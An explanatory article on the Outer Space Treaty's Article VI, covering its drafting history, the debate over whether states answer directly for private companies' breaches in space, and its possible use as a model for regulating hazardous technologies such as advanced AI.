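# The Outer Space Treaty's rule that states answer for private activities, and its use as a model for hazardous technologies

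## What does the Outer Space Treaty make states answer for?

The Outer Space Treaty is the founding agreement of international space law. Its official title begins "Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States", and it covers outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies. Governments negotiated it in the 1960s, chiefly in the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), and the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting. The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 19 December 1966, states began signing it on 27 January 1967 in London, Moscow and Washington, and it entered into force on 10 October 1967. *Status of International Agreements relating to Activities in Outer Space* (UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, 2020) gives these dates. The treaty had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to COPUOS's *Status of International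 Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). Latvia joined that May and Malaysia in October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, which brings the number to 118.

Much of the treaty concerns what governments themselves may do. All states may explore and use space freely, but none may put nuclear weapons in orbit, test weapons of any kind on the Moon, or claim territory anywhere in space. Governments still defend the ban on territorial claims. When Colombia ratified the treaty in 2024, it added a statement claiming a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. The Dutch Treaty Database records that ten governments, including the United States and Russia, have since rejected the statement.

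On Earth, a government regulates a factory mainly because the factory stands on its territory. The treaty bars states from claiming territory in space, and its drafters instead tied private activity to states by making states responsible for it. In *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, Frans von der Dunk remarks on how odd it is that international law denies states sovereignty in space yet holds them "uniquely, directly, and comprehensively responsible" for private operators there.

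Four later treaties build on the 1967 text. The Rescue Agreement of 1968 covers help for astronauts and the return of spacecraft, and the Liability Convention of 1972 covers claims for damage. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires states to keep and share records of what they launch. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to lead to international management of lunar resources, but the major space powers did not join it. At the start of 2025, the Rescue Agreement and the Liability Convention had 100 parties each, the Registration Convention had 76 and the Moon Agreement had 17, according to the same count by the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. More than seventy countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020.

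### Article VI, sentence by sentence

The rule on private activity is in Article VI, which is 129 words long. In *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the law professor Jack Wright Nelson divides the provision into its three sentences, which serve rather different purposes.

Under the opening sentence of Article VI, states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them on. A non-governmental entity is any private actor, such as a company, a university or an amateur radio society with a small satellite. A government must therefore answer to other governments for national activities, including private ones. It is also responsible for "assuring that national activities are carried out in conformity with" the treaty. A company is not a party to the treaty, so no foreign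 government can sue it for breaking Article IV. The treaty's rules apply to a company only through the government that has to make it comply.

The treaty does not define "national activities", and Nelson notes that only the first sentence of the article uses the phrase, while the other two use just "activities". He allows that this may be loose drafting. Most lawyers take the phrase to cover whatever a state's nationals do in space, while a minority limit it to conduct that the law would attribute to the state anyway. There is also no agreed altitude at which outer space begins. Scientists' suggestions have ranged from a few thousand metres to hundreds of thousands of miles, according to von der Dunk, who sees some consensus forming around 100 kilometres. The United States has officially opposed fixing any figure, arguing that new technology could make it confusing.

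Under the next sentence, private activities in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Authorization comes before the activity and in practice usually means a licence. Supervision lasts as long as the activity does, so a state that licensed a satellite and then never checked on it would be in breach even if the satellite operated for twenty years without a problem. The article does not specify what a licence must contain, how closely a regulator must watch, or which state is the "appropriate" one when a mission involves several. A government cannot use a licence to permit what the treaty forbids states to do. Nelson's example is an arms manufacturer that wants to test weapons on the Moon. Article IV forbids states to do this, so no state could lawfully authorize it.

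The last sentence deals with international organizations that states set up to run satellites or launch rockets together. The organization and its member states that are parties to the treaty are both responsible for complying with it, so governments cannot avoid their obligations by acting through a joint body. Only states can join the treaty, but an organization can declare that it accepts the obligations. Intersputnik, a satellite communications organization with 24 member states, told the legal subcommittee of COPUOS in 2026 that it was the first intergovernmental organization to have done so.

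These rules concerned only a few companies in 1967. Commercial providers now carry out about 70 per cent of the world's launches, according to the Völkerrechtsblog post, and in 2025 a rocket launched every 28 hours on average.

### What Articles VII, VIII and IX add

Article VII makes a state liable to pay for damage done by a space object or its parts if the state launches the object, procures the launch, or has the object launched from its territory or facility. Space lawyers call any such state a launching state, and one launch can have several. The liability covers damage to another party to the treaty, or to that party's people and companies, on the ground, in the air or in space. It applies regardless of who owns the object. For example, when a foreign company's satellite is launched from the spaceport in French Guiana, France is a launching state because the spaceport is on French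 territory.

Under Article VIII, the state that has a space object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over the object and any crew while they are in space or on a celestial body, rather as a state does over ships that fly its flag. The registering state's laws apply on board, and it can legally give the operator orders. Ownership of the object stays the same wherever it goes.

Under Article IX, states must conduct their space activities with due regard for the interests of other parties. When exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies, they must avoid "harmful contamination" and damaging changes to the Earth's environment from matter brought back. If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned "by it or its nationals" would cause potentially harmful interference with other parties' peaceful use of space, it must consult internationally before going ahead. The words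 "or its nationals" extend this duty to private experiments. Other parties can also request consultation, but the article does not give them a veto.

### Responsibility, attribution, due diligence, liability

"Responsible" and "liable" have different meanings in space law, although they mean much the same in everyday English. The argument over Article VI depends on this distinction.

State responsibility is the legal consequences a state faces when it breaches an international obligation. The state must stop the breach and repair any injury it caused, and other states may press it to do so. A state can be responsible even if its breach causes no damage. For example, a government that put a nuclear weapon in orbit would be in breach of Article IV from that day, even if the weapon never caused harm and the government later brought it down. The general rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility,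 which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily.

A state can act only through people, so the law needs a test for whose conduct counts as the state's. Attribution means treating the conduct of a person or body as conduct of the state. If a customs officer on duty unlawfully opens a foreign embassy's diplomatic bag, that counts as the state's act even if the officer was defying orders, whereas a thief who opens the same bag acts only for himself.

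Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, so harm alone does not prove that a state breached it. In the *Pulp Mills* case, which Argentina brought against Uruguay over a privately owned mill on the river between them, the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that such a duty requires a state to adopt suitable rules and be vigilant in enforcing them against public and private operators. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but that Argentina had not shown that Uruguay fell short in preventing pollution. Some lawyers interpret Article VI's duty to authorize and supervise similarly. Carmen Márquez Carrasco, in a reply to Nelson on Völkerrechtsblog, describes it as a duty to take "reasonable and proportionate measures".

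In space law, liability is a duty to compensate for damage, and it can arise even when no one has breached an obligation. If a well-built, properly licensed satellite comes down early after a solar storm and a fuel tank lands on a greenhouse in another country, the launching state owes compensation for the greenhouse even if its engineers did everything right.

### The ordinary rule for private conduct

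Under general international law, a state does not answer for the acts of private people or companies merely because they are its citizens or are incorporated there, since this does not make their acts those of the government. Nor does a licence. For example, a ministry that permits a factory to operate has not instructed it to pollute a river.

The Articles on State Responsibility contain exceptions, of which four matter most here. The clearest covers anything that state organs, such as ministries, armies, courts, police forces and town councils, do in an official capacity. A second covers private bodies to which the law has delegated public authority. For example, a security firm that guards prisoners under a government contract exercises a state power, and the state answers for how the guards use it.

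A state also answers for the acts of private people who act on its instructions, or under its direction or control. Courts apply this test strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. It still declined to treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

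Finally, a state may adopt private conduct as its own after the event. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the Court held the following year that the seizure was not at first attributable to Iran. It became so once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. The Court also held Iran responsible for the period before that, because its authorities had a duty to protect the embassy and had done nothing. Private conduct usually leads to state responsibility in this second way, in which the state answers for its own failure to act and the private conduct is not attributed to it.

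### A factory and a satellite

An accident on Earth shows what Article VI changes. Suppose a tank fails at a privately owned chemical plant near a border, solvent runs into a river, and the fishery in the next country collapses. The company is not an organ of its home state, has no public powers, and took no instructions from the government, which has not endorsed the spill. The spill is therefore not the home state's act. The injured state has to show that the home government failed in its own duty, perhaps because its safety law was weak or its inspectors ignored a warning. If the law was sound, the inspections were regular, and the managers had falsified the maintenance records, the claim probably fails, though the fishermen can still sue the company.

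Real disputes have followed this pattern. Fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and timber in Washington State, and the two governments went to arbitration. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another, and that Canada had to make sure the smelter complied. The award is less helpful on compensation than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed to arbitrate and to pay for proven damage.

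Suppose a company in the same home state obtains a licence for a communications satellite and secretly fits it with a nuclear explosive. The regulator reviewed the application carefully and the company lied, so the government is no more at fault than it was over the tank. Under the ordinary rules, that would largely excuse it. On the traditional interpretation of Article VI, which Nelson thinks matches state practice, the state still bears international responsibility, because a non-governmental entity has carried on a national activity that breaches the treaty. Other states would not have to show that the regulator was careless, or wait for anyone to be hurt. The general law allows this, because the Articles on State Responsibility give way where states have agreed on a special rule. Lawyers who hold the minority view would treat the satellite like the chemical plant and ask about attribution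 and care, though even they accept that the state had to license and supervise the company.

If the satellite later fell on a neighbouring country's farmland, Article VII would also apply, and the launching state would owe compensation whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

People who worry about other hazardous technologies have noticed how Article VI differs from the ordinary rules. A private laboratory working on dangerous pathogens, or a company training a very capable AI system, could do serious harm in countries that have no say over it. Under the ordinary rules, those countries would have to prove after the harm that the home government had been careless, while that government and the operator held most of the evidence. Under a rule like Article VI, the home government would have to license the work beforehand and keep supervising it. On the traditional interpretation, it would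 also answer for the operator's breaches, which would give it a strong reason to examine the work closely before licensing it.

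## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union agree to answer for private companies?

Article VI began as a Soviet attempt to keep companies out of space. In June 1962, at the first session of COPUOS's legal subcommittee in Geneva, the Soviet delegation proposed a declaration of basic principles. Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space* reprints the version that the UN circulated that September. The declaration's seventh paragraph would have reserved space activities of any kind "solely and exclusively" to states. This would have barred companies from operating satellites, though they might still have sold them to their governments.

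An American company was about to do that. On 10 July NASA launched Telstar, a communications satellite that the telephone company AT&T had built at its own expense, and by the end of the month it had relayed live television across the Atlantic. On 31 August President Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act, which provided for a new corporation, soon known as Comsat, to run the American part of a worldwide satellite network. Comsat had private shareholders, but the Act reserved half of its shares for telephone and telegraph companies, the President appointed three of its fifteen directors, and federal agencies regulated it. If other states had accepted the Soviet principle, it would have ruled out both Telstar and Comsat's planned business.

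Western governments replied in December 1962 with their own drafts, which Christol also reprints. The British draft gave states equal rights in space "for themselves and for their nationals". The American draft made a state internationally responsible for any launch from its territory or with its "assistance or permission". A government gives permission to someone else, so the Americans were already offering to answer for private launches. But the offer covered only the launch and any damage the vehicle caused on Earth or in the air. It included no duty to license a company or to monitor what its satellite did in orbit.

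That month the General Assembly noted "with regret" that COPUOS had made no legal recommendations. It sent all the drafts back to the committee. In April 1963 the Soviet Union produced a revised text that dropped the words "and exclusively" but still reserved space activities "solely" to states, so only the tone changed.

### The compromise of 1963

The ban was gone eight months later, when the General Assembly unanimously adopted the Declaration of Legal Principles on 13 December 1963. The Declaration's fifth principle contains nearly all of what is now Article VI. The main difference for companies is that the Declaration gives the duty to authorize and supervise them to "the State concerned", while Article VI gives it to "the appropriate State Party".

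The Soviet Union had given up its central demand, that private companies be kept out of space. The United States had conceded more than it first offered. Its draft had treated a private launch as something a government allows and may have to pay for. Under the Declaration, the government also had to license the company beforehand, supervise it afterwards, and answer for what it did throughout the mission.

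Most of the other prohibitions in the Soviet drafts were weakened further. Both versions condemned the use of satellites to gather intelligence over foreign territory, but the Declaration does not mention the subject. The Soviet Union had also wanted states to obtain the agreement of the countries concerned before taking any measure that might hinder others in space, but this became a duty to consult. A ban on war propaganda survived only as a reference in the preamble. Of these demands, the one about private companies had the most influence on the final text, though the drafts alone cannot show whether the two governments traded one point for another.

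General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as treaties do, but the two space powers had said they would respect the principles if the Assembly accepted them unanimously (Robson, 1980, *Soviet Legal Approach to Space Law Issues at the United Nations*). By the time they began drafting a treaty, both had already publicly accepted the rule on private activity, and neither needed to reopen it.

### The treaty negotiation of 1966

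The prospect of astronauts on the Moon brought the two governments back to the subject. On 7 May 1966 President Johnson called for a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a similar treaty on 30 May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June.

The American draft applied only to celestial bodies and had no provision on private activity. The Soviet draft covered all of outer space and turned principle 5 of the Declaration into its Article VI. Under a treaty limited to celestial bodies, even a strict rule on private activity would have applied to no company, because Comsat's satellites orbited the Earth and no company was going to the Moon.

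The 28-member legal subcommittee took up the drafts in Geneva on 12 July. The Canadian delegate, Allan Gotlieb, said the Soviet draft covered more space and the American one more ground, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Second Meeting* (1966). Most delegations preferred the Soviet draft's wider scope, and the Americans accepted it. In return, the Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, offered to consider adding provisions from the American draft, chiefly on sharing scientific information and access to all areas of celestial bodies.

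Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, report that the American delegate then "readily acceded" to the Soviet draft of Article VI and asked for one change. Paul Dembling was NASA's general counsel and Daniel Arons was a lawyer in his office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The Americans wanted to replace "non-governmental bodies corporate" with "non-governmental entities", because "corporate" did not describe the category adequately. Morozov's delegation agreed, which ended debate on the first two sentences of the article.

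The American amendment restored the 1963 Declaration's wording, "non-governmental entities". "Bodies corporate" plainly covers a company or a chartered university, but a government could have argued that it leaves out a partnership, an unincorporated club or an individual. "Entities" makes that argument much harder.

A working group of the subcommittee accepted the article on 1 August 1966. That text, printed in the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966), requires authorization and supervision by "the State concerned". In the treaty that the General Assembly endorsed in December, the phrase is "the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". Dembling and Arons do not discuss the change. They write that delegates at Geneva accepted the article in the form it has in the treaty, and they use the old phrase when they summarize it, which suggests that they saw no difference in substance.

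Changing "the State concerned" to "the appropriate State Party to the Treaty" made the wording more exact in one respect, since a treaty imposes duties only on its parties. The word "appropriate" is harder to explain. "The State concerned" could describe any state with a part in a mission, whereas "the appropriate State Party" sounds like a single state, and the treaty gives no way to identify it.

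Delegates argued much longer over the third sentence of Article VI, on international organizations. Belgium, which belonged to several organizations active in space, joined Britain and Austria in wanting such bodies to be able to take on the treaty's rights and duties themselves. The Austrian delegate, Kurt Herndl, objected that a treaty between states could not bind an organization that had not agreed to it, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966). Others feared that the British proposal would let states escape their obligations by setting up an organization in bad faith. The Soviet Union refused either to exempt organizations or to treat them as the equals of states. The resulting Article XIII, a separate provision on intergovernmental organizations, settled the matter only in part. Several governments had a stake in the rules for organizations,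 whereas the only private operator that Dembling and Arons mention in connection with Article VI is Comsat.

The debate was also short because delegates wanted a treaty before anyone landed on the Moon, so they settled general principles quickly and left the details for later. Dembling and Arons conceded that "authorization" and "continuing supervision" are open to different interpretations, but they thought the article required at least some licensing and enforced compliance with government regulations.

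### What each side wanted

Two Soviet jurists, Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov, later explained the rule in their book *International Space Law*, which Nelson quotes in his Völkerrechtsblog post. They wrote that if a state's social system leads it to let private companies operate in space, "that is its internal affair", but that international cooperation should develop between states, not between states and "private businessmen". The treaty therefore makes the state answer for everything its companies do in space.

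Soviet jurists' later defenses of the treaty are not the best evidence of why their government signed it, but Soviet conduct elsewhere fits their account. Robson relates that in the later talks on liability for damage, Soviet negotiators insisted that only states, not individuals, should be able to bring claims against other states. They also opposed giving international organizations power to enforce the space treaties. Article VI met both preferences. If an American satellite caused trouble, Moscow could take the matter up with Washington and would never have to deal with AT&T. Supervision stayed with each national government, so no international inspector would have reason to visit a Soviet launch site.

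Article VI added little to the Soviet Union's obligations. The country had no private space operators and did not intend to allow any, so it had to answer only for its own agencies, for which it was already responsible. The obligation was formally the same for every party, but of the two superpowers, only the United States had companies to supervise.

American motives have to be inferred from what the United States proposed and what it was already doing at home. Comsat worked under a federal statute and federal regulators, and a private satellite could reach orbit only on a rocket that the government supplied. The United States was therefore authorizing and supervising private space activity before any treaty required it to, and its own 1962 draft had accepted responsibility for launches that it permitted. It had just created a private operator, Comsat, and in exchange for promising to continue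 these practices, it got the proposal to ban private operators dropped.

Dembling and Arons saw that the rule would limit American policy later on. They wrote that nobody doubted governments should control space activity "at its present stage", but that the second sentence of Article VI would forbid "strictly private, unregulated activity" even once such activity had become commonplace. A future Congress could regulate a space business lightly, but could not leave it entirely to the market. The American delegation seems to have accepted this limit in exchange for a change of one phrase.

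Some lawyers think the Soviet Union got the better of the bargain. Charles Stotler, whose argument Nelson summarizes, finds it ironic that the Soviet Union wanted to ban private spaceflight and, on the traditional interpretation of Article VI, ended up turning every private American mission into something close to a government activity for the purposes of international responsibility. The point has some force if that interpretation is right. But the Soviet Union also gave up its proposed ban and accepted that any company could go to space if its government took responsibility. The Soviet draft would have prevented roughly the kind of commercial launch industry that exists today.

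### The other states in the room

The two powers could settle so much between themselves partly because they had chosen which states sat on COPUOS. *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk, 2025) uses diplomatic archives to recount how Washington and Moscow negotiated the membership of the first, temporary committee in 1958. COPUOS had 18 members at first, 24 from 1959 and 28 from the end of 1961, when the UN had more than a hundred. It did not grow again until 1974, by which time states had concluded three space treaties and nearly finished a fourth.

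Space lawyers often describe these years as unusually inclusive, because the committee decided by consensus and the General Assembly adopted its treaties unanimously. Van Eijk calls this inclusiveness a myth and argues that excluding Third World states made the agreement possible. According to Van Eijk, the Americans brought space law to the UN partly to give the process "a veneer of internationalism" and partly to keep out Communist China, which had no UN seat at the time.

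Robson, writing 45 years earlier with Soviet policy in mind, similarly concluded that the two powers negotiated a settlement and smaller states could then accept it or stay out. The consensus rule, on which the Soviet Union had insisted, gave every member a theoretical veto, but once the two powers had agreed, people tended to take the other members' consent for granted.

The records of 1966 only partly support this. Smaller states won some changes but not others. Non-aligned delegations helped extend the treaty from celestial bodies to all of outer space, and developing countries had a phrase about benefiting all countries, whatever their level of development, moved from the preamble into the binding text. India tried and failed to have the treaty confine all of outer space, not only the Moon and other celestial bodies, to peaceful purposes.

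The negotiators had little left to decide about private companies, because the wording came almost unchanged from the 1963 Declaration. When India's delegate, Krishna Rao, reviewed the nine agreed articles on 4 August, he traced the one on private activities to principle 5 of the Declaration and accepted it. Three of the committee's four African members, Chad, Morocco and Sierra Leone, are missing from that day's list of delegates present, as are Albania, Argentina and Lebanon. Dembling and Arons write that all 28 members attended the session, so the six may have missed only some of its meetings. But the 4 August meeting was the one where the subcommittee took stock of everything agreed in Geneva.

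The fourth African member was the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called. Its delegate had told the subcommittee in July that all states should take part in drawing up space law, whether or not they had space programmes. He also proposed that the General Assembly consider creating a United Nations agency for space activities. Such an agency might in time have supervised companies, or at least checked how governments did so. Austria thought the idea deserved thorough study, but the treaty created no such agency and left each government to supervise its own companies.

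## Is a company's breach in space treated as the state's own?

Space lawyers agree that a state must license and supervise its companies, but they have disagreed for decades about whether a properly licensed company's breach of the treaty counts as the state's own. Some argue that the state answers only for what its officials did or failed to do. The dispute is over the opening words of Article VI, which delegates spent little time on in 1966. No international court has ruled on it.

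Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act only if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. This creates a problem when a company acts contrary to the Outer Space Treaty, because the company has no obligations under the treaty and the state, which does, has not itself acted. Article VI of the treaty might solve this problem by attributing the company's conduct to the state. Alternatively, it might give the state an additional obligation to control the company, which the state would breach by failing to do so.

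### The case for direct responsibility

Bin Cheng, a professor of air and space law in London, argued in a 1998 article that a company's breach should be treated as the state's own. *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) sets out his argument, which has become the traditional interpretation. Cheng began with the word "and" in Article VI, which makes states responsible "for national activities" and "for assuring" that those activities comply with the treaty. Treaties often require governments to ensure that private people follow a rule, and lawyers usually understand this as a duty of due diligence. If Article VI contained only the "assuring" clause, it would impose the same duty. But the drafters put another responsibility before that clause and expressly extended that responsibility to non-governmental entities. Cheng concluded that it must be more than a duty to take care.

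The word "and" shows that the sentence contains two responsibilities, but it doesn't show what the first one is. Being responsible for an activity can mean having done it, or it can mean being in charge of it, as a parent is responsible for a child.

Cheng next argued that a treaty's words should be read as adding something. If "national activities" covered only what a state does itself, through its agencies or through companies working under its direction, the opening clause would only repeat the general law. He therefore took the phrase to cover every space activity that a state has legal authority to control, unless another state has a stronger claim to control it. The presumption that words add something carries less weight in a treaty of broad principles, which may repeat existing law for emphasis. Article III, for example, requires states to act in space in accordance with international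 law.

Cheng cited the drafting history as confirmation, since the Soviet Union had accepted private companies in space only on condition that states would answer for them. That compromise gives his view general support but does not show whether "answer for" meant attribution or strict oversight.

He also relied on Article 14 of the Moon Agreement of 1979, which repeats most of Article VI and mentions non-governmental entities under a state's "jurisdiction". The General Assembly adopted that agreement without a vote, so it may show how states understood the earlier treaty. But the word "jurisdiction" appears in Article 14's sentence on authorization and supervision, not in its sentence on responsibility. It therefore helps to show which companies a state must license, but is weaker evidence that their breaches count as the state's own.

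The evidence from national laws has the same problem. New Zealand, for example, requires its nationals to obtain a licence or permit even for some launches abroad. Stotler treats such laws as a sign that governments have accepted Cheng's broad view of national activities, but a government that believed it had only to authorize and supervise would pass the same laws.

### The case against it

Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat who has led his country's delegation to COPUOS's legal subcommittee, published the most thorough reply to Cheng in 2010. He complained that writers on Article VI rarely explain which method of interpretation they use. He used the standard rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which require interpreters to start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Interpreters may use the drafting history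 to confirm that meaning, or to settle it if the words remain ambiguous or lead to an absurd result.

Schmeichel argued that "national activities" ordinarily means "activities of the nation". Article II uses "national" the same way when it forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, which he took to mean appropriation by a state. Article IX refers to activities planned by a state "or its nationals", so the drafters knew how to mention private people. A treaty of basic principles is also an unlikely place for a radical change to the law of state responsibility, and delegates would surely have discussed such a change at length. Schmeichel concluded that the ordinary rules of attribution decide which private activities a state answers for.

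His reading has to account for the phrase "whether such activities are carried on by governmental agencies or by non-governmental entities". The phrase could refer only to companies that work for the state, such as a contractor that flies a military satellite on a ministry's orders. But the sentence contains no such limit, and an impartial reader would probably take it to cover companies in general. The delegates' silence in 1966 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two superpowers had settled the wording three years earlier. Stotler points out that Schmeichel does not consider those earlier records. He adds that the Vienna Convention sets an order of priority for interpreters but does not forbid other aids, such as the presumption against surplus words.

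Steven Bartz, an American lawyer writing in 2025, built on Schmeichel's argument with one about the article's structure. In the opening sentence, the duty to assure conformity with the treaty applies to "national activities". The next sentence omits "national" and requires only authorization and continuing supervision of private activities. Bartz infers that states must ensure that national activities follow the treaty but need only license and supervise purely private ones, and that the treaty does not dictate what the licence must achieve. A government would still have a reason to regulate, because Article VII could make it pay for damage.

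If Bartz is right, a private mission need not conform to the treaty unless some other rule requires the government to prevent the breach. Jack Wright Nelson's Völkerrechtsblog post calls this a loophole, and it would apply to most of today's launches. Cheng had wanted direct responsibility so that states would secure compliance "without any loophole". Bartz's reading also fits poorly with the bargain of 1963, since the Soviet Union had little reason to accept a form of state control that left private operators free to ignore the rules.

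### A duty of care

Capurso (2024) takes a middle position in the doctoral thesis *Private Space Activities*. On this view, Article VI covers private companies and obliges states to make them comply with the treaty, but it does not make a company's conduct the state's own. A state breaches its obligation only if it fails to take proper care.

Capurso reads the opening sentence as making a state responsible "for national activities" and "for assuring" that they conform to the treaty. Under the first phrase, the state answers for the activity itself, and under the second, for its own effort to control it. The opening sentence does not settle which is meant, so Capurso turns to the sentence on authorization and supervision. If every private breach were the state's own, there would be little point in also requiring the state to license companies.

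This argument reverses Cheng's point about surplus words, but the licensing duty would still have a purpose because it applies before anything goes wrong. A government that let a company launch without a licence would break its duty to authorize even if the company committed no breach that could be attributed to the state, so the two obligations can exist side by side.

Capurso reads the article as moving from the general to the specific. States are responsible for national activities, including private ones. When a space agency breaks the treaty, the breach is automatically the state's, since the agency is part of the government. For private companies, the state's responsibility is to assure compliance through licensing and supervision. Capurso argues that the drafting history does not contradict this, because negotiators discussed whether companies could go to space and how to make them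 obey the law. None of their proposals mentions a special regime of responsibility, but none mentions due diligence either.

A close parallel is Article 139 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes states responsible for ensuring that private mining of the deep seabed follows the rules. An international tribunal advised in 2011 that this is a duty of due diligence. But Article 139 has no equivalent of the space treaty's words "for national activities", on which Cheng's argument depends. Capurso regards Article 139's later wording as a clearer statement of the same idea. Someone who agreed with Cheng could say that the space treaty's additional words are the reason for treating the two differently.

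Capurso holds that the duty to assure compliance requires suitable effort, whereas the duties to authorize and supervise require a result. A state with private operators and no licensing system has therefore broken Article VI, whatever its reasons. States may design their licensing systems as they like, as long as the systems are adequate to the danger. The International Law Commission, in its work on hazardous activities, expects much greater care over ultra-hazardous activities and more from governments with greater resources. It also expects governments to keep up with new technology, so licensing rules that were adequate in one decade may not be in the next.

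Capurso argues that a due diligence rule gives governments a reason to write good laws, because a good system can clear them of responsibility. Under direct responsibility, a government would be responsible whether its system was good or bad. But good supervision prevents some breaches, so a state that answers for every breach still has a reason to supervise well. Stotler thinks the prospect of direct responsibility has made governments cautious, perhaps too cautious, and points to their slowness in approving new activities such as mining on the Moon and servicing satellites in orbit. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, alluded to the same concern as a cause of delay.

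### How a special rule displaces a general one

Cheng's reading departs from the ordinary law, which is possible under Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Under that provision, the Articles do not apply "where and to the extent that" special rules of international law govern the same matter, a principle known as *lex specialis*. Marko Milanovic's *Special Rules of Attribution* notes that Article 55 covers the conditions for a wrongful act to exist. Attribution is one of those conditions, so a treaty can change it.

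On Cheng's reading, Article VI replaces the general tests for attributing a company's conduct to the state when that conduct is a space activity. It would no longer matter whether the company had public powers (Article 5), acted on the government's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or had its conduct adopted by the government afterwards (Article 11). The activity would only have to be national. The words "to the extent that" in Article 55 keep the rest of the general law in place, so Article 2 would still require a breach of an obligation and the usual rules on reparation would still apply.

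In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice said that the attribution rules do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act unless there is a "clearly expressed" special rule. In the master's thesis *Democracy's Final Frontier*, McDonald (2025) argues that Article VI is one of the rare provisions that meet this requirement, because it expressly mentions state responsibility, applies it to private entities, and connects it to the treaty's other obligations.

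There is no settled model of what a clear expression looks like. The International Law Commission's example is the Convention against Torture, which covers only torture that officials commit, instigate or tolerate. The Commission wrote that this is "probably" narrower than the general rules, and Milanovic thinks the convention merely defines torture. Article VI is more explicit, but it never says that private conduct "shall be considered an act of the state", the wording the Commission's Articles use for attribution. Article VI's drafters had no reason to use that formula, because they wrote forty years before the Court announced its test.

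Schmeichel and Bartz read the treaty as creating no special rule of attribution, so Articles 5, 8 and 11 apply unchanged. An ordinary launch licence, like a factory's operating permit, does not satisfy any of them. The due diligence reading also leaves the attribution rules unchanged, because it concerns an obligation that the state's own officials fulfil or neglect.

Robison, in *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment* (2020), suggests that a state can also accept responsibility for private conduct in advance, by treaty. He discusses this together with adoption under Article 11, as in the Tehran embassy case. But Article 11 fits poorly because it concerns a state accepting particular conduct as its own. A promise covering a whole class of future activities looks more like a special rule under Article 55. Robison thinks states should narrow that promise so that responsibility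 depends on government control, because space companies now work across several countries and some no longer rely on government money. He expects national legislation to move the law in that direction.

### A satellite in the wrong slot

We can compare the readings using an example adapted from Capurso. A company moves its satellite into an orbital position that its licence does not allow and that is internationally allocated to another state. The other state has a satellite ready to launch and must wait. The regulator had checked the application thoroughly and was tracking the satellite. It noticed the move within hours and ordered the company to reverse it, but the company delays for eight months and the other state loses broadcasting revenue. Suppose also that a government doing the same would breach Article IX by failing to show due regard for another party's interests.

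On Cheng's reading, the licensing state has breached Article IX, because the company's conduct counts as the state's own. It must end the occupation and make full reparation. In the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1928, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". The licensing state would therefore have to free the position and compensate the other state for any revenue that state can show it lost. If money did not cover the injury, the licensing state would also owe a formal acknowledgement or apology. The regulator's vigilance is no defence, though the government may be able to recover the money from the company under domestic law.

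McDonald accepts attribution but would excuse a state that could not have prevented the breach, because no one is legally bound to do the impossible. This is hard to reconcile with attribution. An official's disobedience does not excuse the state, and if the law attributes a company's conduct in the same way, the company's disobedience should not excuse it either. McDonald cites the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court considered what Albania must have known and could have done, which concerns a state's own failure to act. If a state can avoid responsibility by showing that it did everything possible, direct responsibility becomes close to a duty of due diligence.

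On the due diligence reading, the licensing state has not breached Article VI and owes the other state no reparation for the lost revenue. The other state can sue the company in the licensing state's courts. But Capurso counts punishment as part of due diligence, so the government would have to penalize the company for its eight months of defiance. If it did nothing, the state would commit a separate breach of its own. It would then owe reparation for failing to punish the company, but that would not necessarily include the revenue lost earlier.

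Schmeichel's reading leads to the same result for different reasons. The company did not exercise public power or follow the government's instructions, and the government did not adopt its conduct. The state also authorized and supervised the company as Article VI requires. Bartz would go further and say the state never had a duty to make the company comply with Article IX. Article VII would probably not help the other state on any of these readings, because the satellite has not hit or broken anything.

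### Do the readings converge?

Nelson thinks the choice between the traditional and the narrower interpretation rarely affects the outcome. Even under the narrower one, he argues, a state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids states to do. The state must also supervise companies continuously, so it should either detect a breach or be open to the charge that it failed to supervise. Finally, authorizing and supervising a company might in itself make the company's conduct attributable to the state. Varying the government's behaviour in the satellite example would test Nelson's claim.

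| Reading | The regulator is careful | The regulator is careless | The government decides that the satellite will stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng | State answers for the company's breach | State answers for the company's breach and for its own poor supervision | State answers for the breach |
| Due diligence | State does not answer | State answers for failing to assure compliance | State answers for the breach, which it has adopted |
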